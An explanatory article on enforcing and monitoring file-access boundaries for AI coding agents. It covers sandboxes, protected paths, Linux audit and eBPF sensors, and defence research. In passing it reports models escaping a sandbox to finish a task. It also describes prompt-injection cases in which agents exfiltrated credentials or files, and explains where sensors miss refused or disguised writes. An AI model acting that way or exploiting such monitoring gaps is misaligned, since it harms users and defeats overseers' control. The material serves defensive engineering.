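# Monitoring file access and boundaries in AI agent workspaces

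## What a workspace boundary is and what monitoring records

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads source code, edits files, runs commands such as a build or a test suite, and uses the results to choose its next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A coding agent usually has a workspace, which consists of the directories where it should work and the programs and services it may use there. A boundary is the set of software-enforced rules on what the agent's processes may read, write or contact. Monitoring, which is separate from enforcing those rules, means recording what the processes do, or try to do, to files.

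Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks of working without a boundary into three groups: users who direct an agent to do harm, maliciously or carelessly; models that do something harmful nobody asked for; and outside attackers. Attackers often use prompt injection, planting hostile instructions in text that the agent will read. Anthropic has also seen its own models escape a sandbox (an enforced boundary around running programs) to finish a task.

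A hypothetical team runs 1,000 agent sessions a day. In each session, an agent works in its own copy of the same code repository, which holds a project's files and their history, and ends by proposing a change. Nobody watches the sessions as they run. The team wants its agents to edit source code freely but leave certain other files alone, and it wants to know when an agent tries to change one of those files.

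### How an agent changes a file

The language model only produces text. An ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, surrounds it. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness as a loop in which it takes input from the user and the model generates either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for one named action, such as editing a given file or running a given command. The harness carries out or rejects the request and adds the result to the model's next input.

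University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* describes two main ways an agent's action can reach a file. The agent program can edit the file with a built-in tool that runs inside the program's process, or it can run a shell command, which can start other processes that start more. A request to run the tests may start dozens of programs that the model never named. Both routes can reach the same files, but a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

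A route is a way for an agent's action to reach a protected location or anything outside the workspace. Built-in tools and shell commands are two routes, and most installations have more. Claude Code, for example, also starts hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and local MCP servers (helper programs that give the agent extra tools).

### Instructions, permission rules and enforced boundaries

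A protected path is a file or directory that the agent must not change, whether it is inside or outside the workspace. For example, a team might protect the `.git/hooks` directory in an agent's copy of the repository. Git automatically runs scripts in that directory during events such as commits, so a script left there by an agent could run later, outside the session, with someone else's access.

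The simplest measure is a sentence in the prompt, or in the instruction file that the agent reads at the start of a session. This sentence shapes what the model tries to do but, as Anthropic points out in its permissions documentation, doesn't change what the agent program allows. Models follow most reasonable instructions most of the time, but an attacker can write instructions too. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but contained a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The model complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had entered the prompt, there was nothing unusual for the model's built-in defences to detect.

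A permission rule is firmer because the agent program applies it before a tool runs and the model cannot override it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require it to ask a person, then rules that allow an action, and it applies the first match. This works well for built-in editing tools, because the request names the file and the program can compare its path with the one in the rule. It works less well for shell commands, because the rule matches the text of the command and may not match when the same program is started in a different form. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule of this sort is not a security boundary around the program it names. Permission rules also do not constrain what a process does once it is running, as lecture slides from UT Austin note about Claude Code.

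An operating-system boundary restricts what a running process can do. Every program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, and the kernel can deny the request. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux to set these limits. They apply to a command and every process it starts, however the command is written.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and their child processes. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in file tools, hooks and MCP servers all run outside it. The sandbox is off by default. If it is turned on but cannot start, for instance because a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. Claude Code may also retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside, subject to approval. Administrators can change each of these defaults, and a team with 1,000 unattended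 sessions has good reason to, because otherwise its processes may run without the boundary defined in its settings file. To restrict access that the sandbox doesn't cover, the team can add permission rules for the built-in tools, or run the whole agent program inside a container or a virtual machine.

### Why operating-system boundaries spread

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed a user's approval for writes, commands and network access. By Anthropic's account, users grew tired of this within weeks and approved roughly 93% of the prompts they saw. Anthropic also observed that the more prompts people see, the less attention they pay to each one. This is more worrying than the high approval rate, which proves little by itself because most requests may well have been harmless.

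In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a sandbox so that the agent could work within fixed limits without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use, but did not describe how the company measured this. The figure does not show how much damage the sandbox prevented.

If each of the invented team's sessions raised 20 prompts, the team would face 20,000 a day, which would take about 55 hours to answer at ten seconds each. An 84% cut would leave 3,200 prompts, which would still take nearly nine hours, more than one person's working day. Both companies now offer to pass the remaining approvals to a second model. This reduces the workload, but the model will misjudge some requests. Anthropic says its version catches roughly 83% of overeager actions, so about one in six gets through. A kernel can refuse a write without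 a person or model having to judge the request at that moment.

Codex works similarly. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default in which the operating system confines commands, typically to the current workspace, and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for permission.

### Refusing a write and recording it

Enforcement makes a forbidden write fail, while monitoring lets someone learn of the attempt. In agent software these are often separate settings with different defaults, though people tend to assume that one brings the other. Codex turns on its sandbox by default but not its telemetry, the stream of event records that a program sends to a central log. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that Claude Code likewise exports its tool activity only after someone enables the export.

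With Codex, two settings are enough to produce all four combinations for an attempted write outside the workspace:

| | Log export on | Log export off |
|---|---|---|
| **Sandbox on** | The write fails, and a central log receives the command and its result | The write fails, and the central log receives nothing |
| **Full access, no sandbox** | The write can succeed, and the central log receives the command and its result | The write can succeed, and the central log receives nothing |

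The top right cell is the default. It protects the files, but the team will not learn, for example, that one agent in fifty is repeatedly refused the same access. The lower left cell suits a team that wants to see what its agents need before it blocks anything. A monitored path, as distinct from a protected path, is a file or directory where a team records changes or attempted changes, whether or not it blocks writing there.

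Enforcement can interfere with monitoring. Anthropic built an early version of its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, inside a full virtual machine. Corporate security teams then asked why their endpoint detection software, which monitors the processes on each computer, could not see inside. The isolation that contained the agent had also blocked this software. So far, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. OpenAI (2026) makes the general point that control is "only half the job" in an account of how it runs Codex on its own premises.

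### One write, from request to alert

In one of the team's 1,000 sessions, the task is to repair a failing test. The repository's instructions list `make setup` as the first step for newcomers, so the model generates a tool call for that command. The agent program checks the command text against its permission rules, finds no rule that blocks it, and runs the command inside the sandbox. The command starts a script that, among other things, tries to copy a small formatting check into `.git/hooks`. A permission rule that matches command text could not have caught this write, because the text `make setup` doesn't mention that directory.

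The copying program now tries to create a file there. The sandbox has made the directory read-only for this process and everything else the command started, so the kernel returns an error ("Read-only file system" on Linux) and leaves the directory unchanged. This is a denied write, meaning that the boundary blocked an attempt to create, change, rename or delete a file.

Software unrelated to security determines what happens next. The copying program reports its failure to the script, which may stop or ignore the error and continue. The agent program returns any output to the model, which may carry on without the formatting check, try something else, or request a rerun of the command outside the sandbox.

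A sensor is any component that records file events, such as the agent program's own log, a kernel audit record or a periodic comparison of files. An event that no sensor picks up leaves no record. When telemetry is on, Codex emits one event for the decision to allow a tool call and another for its result, which includes the duration, a success flag and a snippet of the output. These events describe the tool call, not each file that the command touched. If the script stopped at the error, the team's log will show a failed command, probably with the error message. If the script ignored the error and finished normally, the log may show a successful `make setup` like hundreds of others that day.

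What monitoring records also depends on the operating system. vx's *src/exec/sandbox-runtime.ts* documents a tool that runs tasks inside Anthropic's sandbox software. It notes that refused actions are recorded in a structured store on macOS, but that Linux has no such store. It also acknowledges that on Linux a program can fail to read a hidden file, suppress the error and keep running without any violation being noticed. A refused write could go unnoticed in much the same way.

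An alert is a recorded event, or a group of events, that a rule sends to a person or an automatic response. The team might have a rule that reports every recorded refusal under `.git/hooks`. At OpenAI, when security software on a computer flags unusual Codex activity, an AI triage agent checks the Codex logs for the original request, tool activity, approvals and any network decisions. It sends its analysis to the security team, who must distinguish expected behaviour and honest mistakes from cases that need escalation. They could probably review the `make setup` refusal quickly.

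### Bypasses, coverage and error rates

When a write is denied, the boundary has worked. A bypass is an effect that the team intended the boundary to prevent but that happened anyway, whether or not any sensor recorded it. The written rules may not fully cover what the team intended. In one case that an outside party reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file led Claude Cowork to upload files from the user's workspace to an attacker's account through an address on the approved list. The network filter applied its rule correctly, but the rule didn't prevent the upload. A team that has never written down what its boundary is for will have trouble deciding whether an event like this is a bypass.

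Coverage is the share of tools, processes, paths and routes that a sensor can observe. A sensor that observes only sandboxed shell commands misses edits made by a built-in tool, and no alert rule can make up for that.

Two probabilities describe how well the monitor as a whole performs. Call an action that the team has ruled out a violation, whether the boundary stopped it or not. Sensitivity is then the probability that a violation of a stated kind produces an alert, and the false alarm rate is the probability that a session without a violation produces one:

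- sensitivity = P(alert | violation of the stated kind)
- false alarm rate = P(alert | no violation in the session)

Suppose 10 of the day's 1,000 sessions contain a violation, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The team can expect alerts from 8 of those 10 sessions and from about 10 of the other 990, so a little under half of the flagged sessions contain a violation. If only one session in 1,000 contains a violation, the same monitor still produces about 10 false alarms a day but an average of only 0.8 true ones, so more than nine in ten alerts are false.

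The kind of violation a sensitivity figure covers matters as much as the percentage. A monitor may catch nearly every attempt to create a file in `.git/hooks` from a shell command and miss every attempt made through a helper program, and a single averaged figure would hide this. The team also cannot work out sensitivity from alerts alone, because they don't include the violations the monitor missed. It needs a known number of violations, which seeded tests provide. A seeded test is a harmless violation that someone makes deliberately to see whether the monitor reports it.

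## Choosing which paths to protect and watch

Before a team can count violations, it has to write down which files its agents must leave alone. It can start by listing what a session must write to do its job, then list what no session should ever change. Finally, it can go through everything still writable and identify which programs outside the boundary will later read or run each file. The last step takes longest because many ordinary project files are instructions for other programs.

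### What a session has to write

The agent's defaults are a reasonable starting point. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the working directory, a per-user temporary directory and any directory the user has added. Codex counts the current directory and temporary directories such as `/tmp` as its workspace. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, confines writes on macOS to the project directory by default but leaves reads and network access broadly open, according to *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

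If a tool such as npm or terraform has to write somewhere else, Anthropic recommends allowing that one path with an `allowWrite` entry rather than excluding the tool from the sandbox, because an excluded command runs with the user's full access. The entry should be narrow. OpenAI makes all of `~/development` writable in its own deployment, which is convenient for someone working on several projects. But if the invented team kept its 1,000 daily copies side by side in such a directory, any session could write into another session's copy.

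### What no session should change

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The guidance requires blocking agents from writing outside their workspace and from writing to agent configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace.

The first block covers files that take effect without anyone opening them. A shell runs `~/.zshrc` each time it starts. Changing an address in `~/.gitconfig` or `~/.curlrc` can redirect sensitive data to an attacker, and a fake `python` program in `~/.local/bin` may run in place of the real one. The second block covers hooks, skills and MCP settings, which can start programs outside the sandbox. It also covers instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which shape the agent's behaviour in later sessions.

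NVIDIA arranges its rules in four tiers:

1. A company-wide list closes critical files outside the workspace, and no user can override it.
2. The agent reads and writes freely inside the workspace, except for configuration files.
3. Specific exceptions cover access that a particular function needs, such as reading one named key.
4. The boundary refuses everything else unless a person approves the individual case.

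In unattended sessions, the fourth tier amounts to a refusal. The exceptions in the third tier therefore matter more, because nobody is there to correct an omission.

### Claude Code's protected paths

Claude Code puts much of this into practice. Even inside directories where sandboxed commands may write, its sandbox refuses writes to four groups of paths:

- In the working directory and every directory above it, the sandbox closes the `.claude` settings files, the `.claude` subdirectories for skills, agents, commands and hooks, and `.mcp.json`. It also closes files that Claude Code runs on its own, such as `.claude/scheduled_tasks.json`.
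- In the working directory only, it closes shell startup files such as `.bashrc`, the `.gitconfig` file, the editor directories `.vscode` and `.idea`, and `hooks` and `config` inside `.git`.
- It closes files that would turn the working directory into a bare Git repository, which keeps Git's internal files at the top level. Git could then take its settings and hooks from files that the agent had written.
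- In the user's own `~/.claude` directory it closes most of the contents, along with `~/.claude.json` and the stored credentials.

These files are closed because of what other programs do with them, even though many sit among source code that the agent may edit. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit them could grant itself permissions, or add a hook or MCP server that Claude Code would then run outside the sandbox. Startup files and the scripts in `.git/hooks` can run later with someone else's access.

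Neither an `allowWrite` entry nor a rule that permits edits lifts the protection on these paths, even if it names the exact file. This matters because teams often write broad rules, such as one that allows edits throughout a project, without thinking of the settings files inside it. The only way to lift the protection is to set `filesystem.disabled`, which removes filesystem isolation for every path. Claude Code ignores `filesystem.disabled` in a project's own settings, so a downloaded repository can't turn off isolation.

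The permission system has a separate list, which also includes files that package managers and development tools act on, such as `.npmrc`, `.cargo`, `.husky`, `.devcontainer` and `.pre-commit-config.yaml`. Claude Code applies this list before it reads the allow rules in settings files, so those rules cannot approve writes to these files in advance. In `default` mode, Claude Code asks a person to approve the write, and in `auto` mode it asks a second model. It refuses the write in `dontAsk` mode and allows it in `bypassPermissions` mode. For unattended sessions, `dontAsk` comes closest to NVIDIA's advice.

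The permission list includes `.husky`, which often holds scripts that run at each commit, but the sandbox's list does not. Permission rules don't apply to a script that is already running, so a team that wants to stop scripts from writing to such files should add them to the sandbox's `denyWrite` setting. The Config tab of the `/sandbox` panel then shows most of the resulting paths for that machine.

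### Where other agents draw the line

Codex and Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, protect fewer kinds of file but restrict access to Git's directory more tightly. The table compares their documented defaults with Claude Code's sandbox and NVIDIA's advice.

| | Closed inside a writable project | Can the user reopen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sandbox | Agent settings and extensions, shell startup files, editor settings, `.git/hooks` and `.git/config` | Only by turning off filesystem isolation for every path |
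| Codex | All of `.git`, plus `.agents` and `.codex` if they exist as directories | Yes for `.codex`, by an explicit override in a permission profile |
| Zed | All Git metadata | Not while the command runs in the sandbox |
| NVIDIA's guidance | All agent configuration and instruction files | No, a person must edit the file by hand |

Git records each commit in `.git`, so a sandboxed command under the Codex or Zed defaults can edit source files but cannot commit them. If every session must end with a proposed change, the invented team needs a program outside the sandbox to make the commit. Claude Code blocks writes only to the two parts of `.git` that can cause other programs to run, so sandboxed commands can still commit.

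NVIDIA recommends more protection for instruction files than the products provide. Neither of Anthropic's two lists includes a `CLAUDE.md` file at the top of a repository, though every later session in that repository may read it. The invented team decides to block its agents from editing this file. Agents can still suggest new wording in the text of a proposed change, and a person can make the edit.

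### Files that stay writable and run later

Some dangerous files have to stay writable because editing them is part of the agent's job. OpenAI's *Permissions* advises treating writes to scripts, build steps, package manager hooks and shared directories as sensitive, since later tools or users may execute those files outside the sandbox. Zed's *Sandboxing* gives the example of a `Makefile`, which an agent may edit inside the sandbox and a developer may later run in an ordinary terminal.

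For each file of this kind, the team should record which program reads it next, what access that program has, and whether a person sees the change first. A `Makefile` edit appears in the proposed change, where a reviewer can catch it. But a reviewer who opens the proposed branch in an editor may run a Rust macro before reading it. Zed notes that rust-analyzer, which editors run in the background to check Rust code, executes certain macros automatically.

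Blocking these files would stop legitimate work, so the team leaves them writable and makes any changes to them easy for the reviewer to notice. For example, it might put every edit to a build script at the top of the proposal.

### Paths that change or do not exist yet

The file at a given path can change. A symbolic link is a file that redirects any program opening it to another path. According to Zed, an agent with write access to a directory may be able to replace an entry there with a link to somewhere else. A rule about the original path may then apply to the wrong file. On Linux, Zed opens the path once and holds on to the underlying file, but it can't guarantee this for Windows files reached through the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

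If a link appears at the path of a protected settings file during a session, Claude Code's sandbox also protects the file the link points to, starting with the next command. The team should store the resolved location of every path on its list and record both the path and that location when a write occurs. It should also record any new link at a protected path separately, whatever the link points to.

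Some boundaries fix their rules when the sandbox starts, so they may not protect files that don't exist yet. Zed warns that on Linux an agent working in a directory without a Git repository could create a `.git` directory there. Claude Code on Linux protects the path of a missing file by placing an empty read-only file there while a command runs, then removing it. If something kills the session first, the placeholder remains. A sensor that compares files before and after will report it as new, so the team needs a rule that recognises these leftovers. The team can avoid much of this trouble by creating the protected files and directories in its template before any session begins.

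### Shared Git directories

Git can attach several working directories, called worktrees, to one repository. Each worktree has a small `.git` file that points to a shared directory. Sharing that directory saves disk space, so a team with 1,000 sessions a day might well choose worktrees.

Using worktrees also means that sessions share state. Claude Code permits writes to the shared Git directory, except to `hooks` and `config`, so that commits work. One session could therefore move or delete a branch that another is using. OpenAI makes both the shared directory and the pointer file read-only. The invented team gives each session a full clone, which uses more disk but leaves no shared Git directory to watch. If the team later switches to worktrees, it will have to record changes to the shared branches.

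### Shared temporary directories

Nearly every program needs a place for temporary files, so boundaries tend to leave `/tmp` open. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that this can expose information. They gave agents 105 software issues and asked which files a fix would have to change. To keep the correct answers hidden, a guard on the agents' code blocked access to the user's home directory, except for the project copy and the Python installation.

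For most of the configurations tested, however, the guard allowed access to the machine's shared temporary directory. In 44 issue runs the agent's code searched `/tmp`, usually after guessing that the repository was there. In 4 of those runs the search output included files from the researchers' own analysis tools that listed correct answers. The guard did not flag these searches, and the researchers found the problem only when they audited the logs afterwards. They repeated the affected runs under a stricter guard, which gave each run a private temporary directory and blocked the shared one. Under the stricter guard, 52 issue runs included attempts to use the shared directory, and the guard blocked every attempt.

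These were searches, and the study reports no damage to other people's files, but it shows that agents end up in `/tmp` through ordinary wrong guesses, with no attacker involved. If the directory is also writable, one session could change files that another depends on.

The remedy is a private temporary directory for each session. Zed provides a fresh `/tmp` for each terminal command on Linux, and Codex profiles can deny access to the shared directories. Claude Code's temporary directory is private to each user, so all 1,000 sessions could share it if they run under one service account. The team therefore runs each session in its own container with its own `/tmp`.

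### The monitor's own logs and settings

An agent that can edit the monitor's records can remove evidence by accident, for example while clearing space on a full disk. The monitor's files therefore belong where the agent cannot write. NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* describes one such arrangement in NemoClaw, a package that runs the OpenClaw agent in a sandbox. In that sandbox, system settings in `/etc` and logs in `/var/log` are read-only, and the agent cannot alter the controls after the sandbox starts.

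Putting the whole agent program in an outer sandbox makes this harder. Anthropic lists `~/.claude` and `~/.claude.json` among the paths that must stay writable because Claude Code uses them, so the outer sandbox cannot protect settings stored there. The team keeps the setting that turns on log export in an administrator's file elsewhere and mounts it read-only.

### The invented team's list

The team gives each path one of four marks. "Block" means the boundary refuses the write without alerting anyone, although a sensor may still record the attempt. "Block and alert" also notifies someone. "Record only" leaves the path writable and keeps a record for later review, and "ignore" leaves it writable without keeping a record.

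| Path | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `src/`, `tests/` | Ignore | Editing these is the task, and the proposed change shows the result |
| `build/`, private temporary directory | Ignore | The team deletes both when the session ends |
| `Makefile`, `package.json` | Record only | Tasks may need to edit them, but developers later run what they contain |
| Shared package cache | Record only | Installations write here, and later sessions install from it |
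| `CLAUDE.md` | Block | Later sessions read it as instructions, though most attempts to edit it will be harmless |
| `.npmrc`, `.husky/`, `.pre-commit-config.yaml` | Block | Package managers and commit tools act on them on developers' machines |
| The machine's shared `/tmp` | Block | It may hold other sessions' files, but agents try it too often for an alert |
| `.github/workflows/` | Block and alert | The build server runs these files and may hold credentials |
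| `.git/hooks`, `.git/config` | Block and alert | Git may later run programs from them outside the session |
| `.claude/` settings and hooks, `.mcp.json` | Block and alert | They can widen the agent's access or start programs outside the sandbox |
| `~/.bashrc`, `~/.gitconfig`, `~/.local/bin` | Block and alert | No task needs them, and other programs use them automatically |
| The monitor's logs and settings | Block and alert | A change could hide every other event |

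A few of these choices depend on the team's habits. The team can ignore build output only because they delete it, and a team that publishes files straight from `build/` would need to watch that directory closely. The package cache is a compromise, since it would be safer to give each session a read-only cache and a private place for new downloads, but sessions would then fetch some packages many times a day.

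Ordinary setup scripts will trigger some alerts, as the `make setup` example showed. The team can prevent these alerts by having its agents skip the step that installs hooks.

### The cost of a poor list

A list that covers too many paths causes failures and unnecessary alerts. Suppose the team had marked the shared `/tmp` "block and alert" and left agents to find their private directory themselves. About 530 of the runs by Fattha and colleagues used the stricter guard, and roughly one in ten of those tried the shared directory. At the same rate, the team would receive about 100 alerts a day. If each took three minutes to review, the team would spend five hours a day on agents' wrong guesses about which directory to use. The real rate could be quite different, since the agents in those runs had a different task and different tools.

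When protecting a path blocks work, people feel pressure to make exceptions. For instance, Git cannot finish a merge if it has to replace a file that the sandbox doesn't allow it to change. Someone may respond by excluding Git from the sandbox, which removes far more protection than blocking that file provided. Anthropic warns that a broad exclusion can let the agent write a file and then run it with the user's full access. A shorter list of protected paths that people leave in force may well protect more than a longer one full of exemptions.

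A list that is too narrow causes no harm on most days. But if the team had copied only the sandbox's list, a session could have changed a commit script in `.husky/` without being blocked or triggering an alert. Once a reviewer approved the proposal, the script would run on the machine of every developer whose project uses it. NVIDIA describes the same risk from a malicious hook configuration in a repository, which can affect everyone who clones the repository.

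The team will probably notice an overly wide entry within a day because it will make sessions fail, but a missing entry may go unnoticed until someone looks for it. The team should therefore repeat the third step, asking what later reads or runs each writable file, whenever the repository gains a new build tool, package manager or editor extension.

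## Choosing where to record file activity

The invented team has marked each path on its list and now needs a sensor to record what happens at those paths. A sensor can sit at several points between the model's tool call and the disk. For each kind of sensor, the team needs to know whether it records refused attempts or only completed changes, whether it identifies the responsible process, how it can lose events, and how much overhead it adds.

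### The agent program's tool log

The agent program already handles every tool call, so logging the calls takes little extra work. The program is also the only one of these sensors that routinely links an action to its task and any approval.

How well the log records a refused write depends on what refused it. When a permission rule blocks a built-in edit, the agent program applies the rule itself, so it can log the exact path. When the kernel refuses a write inside a shell command, the program receives only the command's output and exit status, which is why the refused `make setup` write could be mistaken for a success.

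The log records the tool but not the process that accessed the file. It can lose events if export is off, if the program crashes before sending its latest records, or if the program truncates long output.

### inotify and fanotify

Linux offers two interfaces that notify a program when files change. The older one, inotify, needs no special privileges and uses few resources. It reports events such as a file being opened, modified, created, moved or deleted. A write that the boundary blocks changes nothing, so it produces no modification event.

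According to *inotify(7)*, events don't identify the user or process that caused them. If several sessions share a package cache, inotify can show that a package changed but not which session changed it. It also can't reliably count file events, because the kernel merges identical successive events that the listener hasn't yet read. Each subdirectory needs its own watch, and files may appear in a new subdirectory before the listener can add one, so the manual suggests scanning the subdirectory right after adding the watch. When the event queue is full, the kernel drops further events but always adds a marker that events were lost.

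The newer interface, fanotify, reports the process ID and can cover an entire filesystem. It can also block an attempt to open, read or execute a file until the listener allows or refuses it. The listener can therefore record every access it refuses, and it can have the kernel write those decisions to the audit log. However, an earlier control, such as a read-only mount, usually rejects a write before fanotify notifies the listener. According to *fanotify(7)*, the kernel allows all pending requests if the listener closes its connection.

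Sandboxes can also hide file access from fanotify. Bubblewrap gives a command its own set of mounts, the points where filesystems attach to the directory tree. A fanotify listener that watches one mount receives no events when a command accesses the same file through another. The team can avoid this by watching the whole filesystem.

Neither interface reports changes made through memory mapping, where a program edits a file's contents as if they were part of its own memory. They also miss changes that another computer makes on a network filesystem.

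### The Linux audit system

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open, rename or delete a file. The Linux audit system normally checks its rules when a system call ends and records the calls that match. The result is available by then, so a rule can select calls that failed. Each record identifies the process, its program and its user. This makes the audit system the most direct source of information about denied writes on Linux.

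Linux audit needs careful rules, though. *audit.rules(7)* (Grubb, 2023) shows how to select real users' processes by excluding those without a login ID. An agent started by a background service usually has no login ID, so a team that copied this filter could exclude all 1,000 sessions without noticing.

A rule for a directory covers everything beneath it except other mounts, unless an administrator sets an option to treat a mounted subdirectory as part of the tree. Since a sandbox may mount a protected directory separately to make it read-only, the team should check that its rules still apply there. Operations that a program submits through io_uring, a Linux interface for queuing many requests at once, need separate rules.

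The audit system slows programs because the kernel has to compare their system calls with the rules, and each added rule increases the delay. Grubb recommends combining several system calls into one rule where possible.

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, counted an average of 28,167 file, process and network requests in a software repair task that took about a minute. At that rate, the team's sessions would make about 28 million requests a day, and logging them all at one kilobyte per record would take up 28 gigabytes a day.

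Bursts of activity can also cause lost events. By default, the kernel queues only 64 audit events for the audit daemon, the background program that writes them to disk, and *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)* warns that a burst can overrun this queue. If the team recorded every request and the daemon stalled, a single session could fill the queue in about a seventh of a second.

When the queue is full, the kernel waits up to 60 seconds by default, according to Ubuntu's manual, so a stalled daemon can hold up the agent's work. If there is still no room, a setting called the failure flag determines whether the kernel drops the event silently, writes a message to the kernel log, or halts the whole machine. By default, it writes a message, but Debian's manual says that people running secure environments will probably want the machine to halt.

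Halting the machine would end every session on it because of one burst of events. The team instead records only refusals and changes to listed paths, enlarges the queue, and forwards the kernel's messages about lost events to its central log.

### One refusal, several errors

A program whose write fails receives an error code from the kernel. Three codes account for most refusals by a boundary on Linux:

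- `EACCES`, "Permission denied", usually means that the file's permissions or a security module such as Landlock refused access.
- `EPERM`, "Operation not permitted", can come from a file marked as unchangeable, a filter on system calls or a fanotify listener.
- `EROFS`, "Read-only file system", means that the file is on a mount that allows no writes. Bubblewrap produces this error when it makes a directory read-only.

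The same attempt to access a file can produce different errors on two machines, depending on which control blocks it first, and a rule that selects one error misses the others. Grubb's example for failed access uses separate rules for `EACCES` and `EPERM`, but neither would match the `make setup` write, which failed with `EROFS`. If the team copied the example unchanged, its audit log would not record the writes that the sandbox blocked.

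The example also covers only attempts to open a file. Creating a directory, renaming a file and deleting one use separate system calls, and a denied write can involve any of them. The team therefore writes rules for all these calls and for each of the three errors. It gives every rule the same key, a label that the audit system adds to each matching record, so one search finds all the records.

Recording every failed call would avoid the need to list errors. But programs constantly look for optional files that do not exist, and each unsuccessful search would add a record.

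Some refusals produce the same errors as ordinary faults. Since Linux 6.13, certain fanotify listeners can refuse an access with other errors, including `ENOSPC`, which normally means that the disk is full. Landlock can return `EXDEV`, the error for a move between two filesystems, when it blocks a move between directories. Before writing audit rules, it helps to trigger a refusal from each control in use and note which error it returns.

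### Landlock's audit records

Landlock lets a Linux program without administrator rights restrict its own access and that of any process it starts. Since Linux 6.15, the kernel can write an audit record when Landlock refuses an access. The record identifies the missing right and, for a file, the path. Related records identify the process. Because the refusal is recorded directly, nobody has to guess which error code to look for.

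By default, Landlock logs refusals only for the program that set up the restriction, not for programs that replace it or that it later launches. In most agent sandboxes, a small launcher sets the restriction and then starts the shell that runs the agent's commands. Unless the launcher requests logging for later programs, most of the refusals that matter to the team will be missing from the log.

These records pass through the same queue as other audit events and can get lost there. Landlock partly compensates by counting refusals. If it has logged a refusal for a restricted group of processes, it writes a final record when the group ends that gives the total, including refusals it did not log. A total higher than the number of refusal records received shows that some are missing.

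Landlock does not record successful writes or refusals by other controls. The invented team's sandbox relies on read-only mounts, so Landlock would not record the `make setup` write.

### eBPF programs and Agent-Warden

An eBPF program is a small program that an administrator loads into the running Linux kernel, where it runs whenever a chosen event occurs. Its author decides which events to record and whether to include failed operations. Writing and maintaining one takes more skill than writing audit rules, but the program can combine events in ways that audit rules cannot.

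Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built a sensor of this kind to trace an agent's influence through processes and files. It marks the agent's process at the start and spreads the mark by four rules:

1. A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it, and a process keeps its mark when it loads a different program.
2. When a marked process successfully writes to a regular file, the file receives the mark and keeps it if renamed.
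3. When an unmarked process successfully reads a marked file, the process receives the mark.
4. When a marked child process ends, its parent receives the mark.

In the main test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. Langfuse, which records traces inside an agent application, did not record what happened after the file left the application. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 of its runs, on both types of processor. Cui and colleagues designed the chain in advance, so the result shows that the rules work as intended but does not measure how often they would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

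Agent-Warden deliberately excludes failed operations. It waits for the result of each call and spreads the mark only if the call succeeds, because a refused write transfers no data and so creates no real link between the agent and the file. That makes sense for tracing influence, but a team using only Agent-Warden would have no record of the refused write to `.git/hooks`.

Over 90 rounds of measurement, recording file activity added an average of only 0.2% to 3.5% to the run time of a workload of repeated process starts, reads, writes and renames. On a desktop processor, the 0.2% average increase was smaller than the variation between rounds. On a slower ARM processor, both versions added 3.5%. The workload was synthetic, so a large build could produce a different result.

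The sensor still does not follow memory-mapped changes or io_uring operations, and a file can lose its mark when the machine runs short of memory or restarts. The fourth rule can also mark a parent that never used its child's output. The mark shows only that some monitored agent was involved. On a machine where hundreds of monitored sessions share a package cache, most processes could soon carry the mark, and the team would have to search the recorded links to find the session responsible.

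### Deciding before the call runs

A sensor may report a deletion accurately, but only after the file is gone. Joos and Pradel's system, AgentBouncer, intercepts system calls before the kernel carries them out. The kernel pauses each call and passes it to a separate process, which allows or refuses it. Fixed rules and earlier decisions settle nearly all requests. In runs without an attack, only about eight requests per task went to a language model, which judged whether the access was necessary for the task and safe.

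Joos and Pradel tested this with 340 attacks, combining 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering them. The attacker could add instructions to the task, supply a malicious tool, leave a harmful script on the machine, or hide one in the repository's tests. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41% to 10.59%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

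Several of the defences compared read only the transcript, which contains the prompt, tool calls and tool outputs, so they can miss what a tool does to files while it runs. In one attack, a tool called `validate_patch` checked a patch as advertised but also deleted a system file that holds group passwords, and the transcript contained nothing suspicious. Drift, which checks each tool call against a plan, let through every attack of this type and every attack hidden in a script or in the repository's tests. Overall, 83.53% of the attacks in the comparison succeeded against it.

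Another transcript-based defence limited attack success to 11.47%, but mainly by blocking most tool calls. Without an attack, it blocked 71.57% of harmless calls, and the agent completed only 1.18% of its tasks.

AgentSentinel monitors system events and stops the responsible process when it flags one as unsafe. It detected much more than Drift, but 33.82% of the attacks still succeeded. In 24 cases the attack did all its damage even though AgentSentinel stopped the process, and in another 37 it acted after some of the damage was done. A sensor that reports events afterwards can still support an investigation, but protected paths need a control that blocks writes before they happen.

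The exact margins may not hold for other installations, because Joos and Pradel tested a single agent program and had to adapt some of the competing defences to it. The pattern of misses is more likely to hold elsewhere, because a defence that relies only on transcripts has no record of what a harmless-looking tool did internally.

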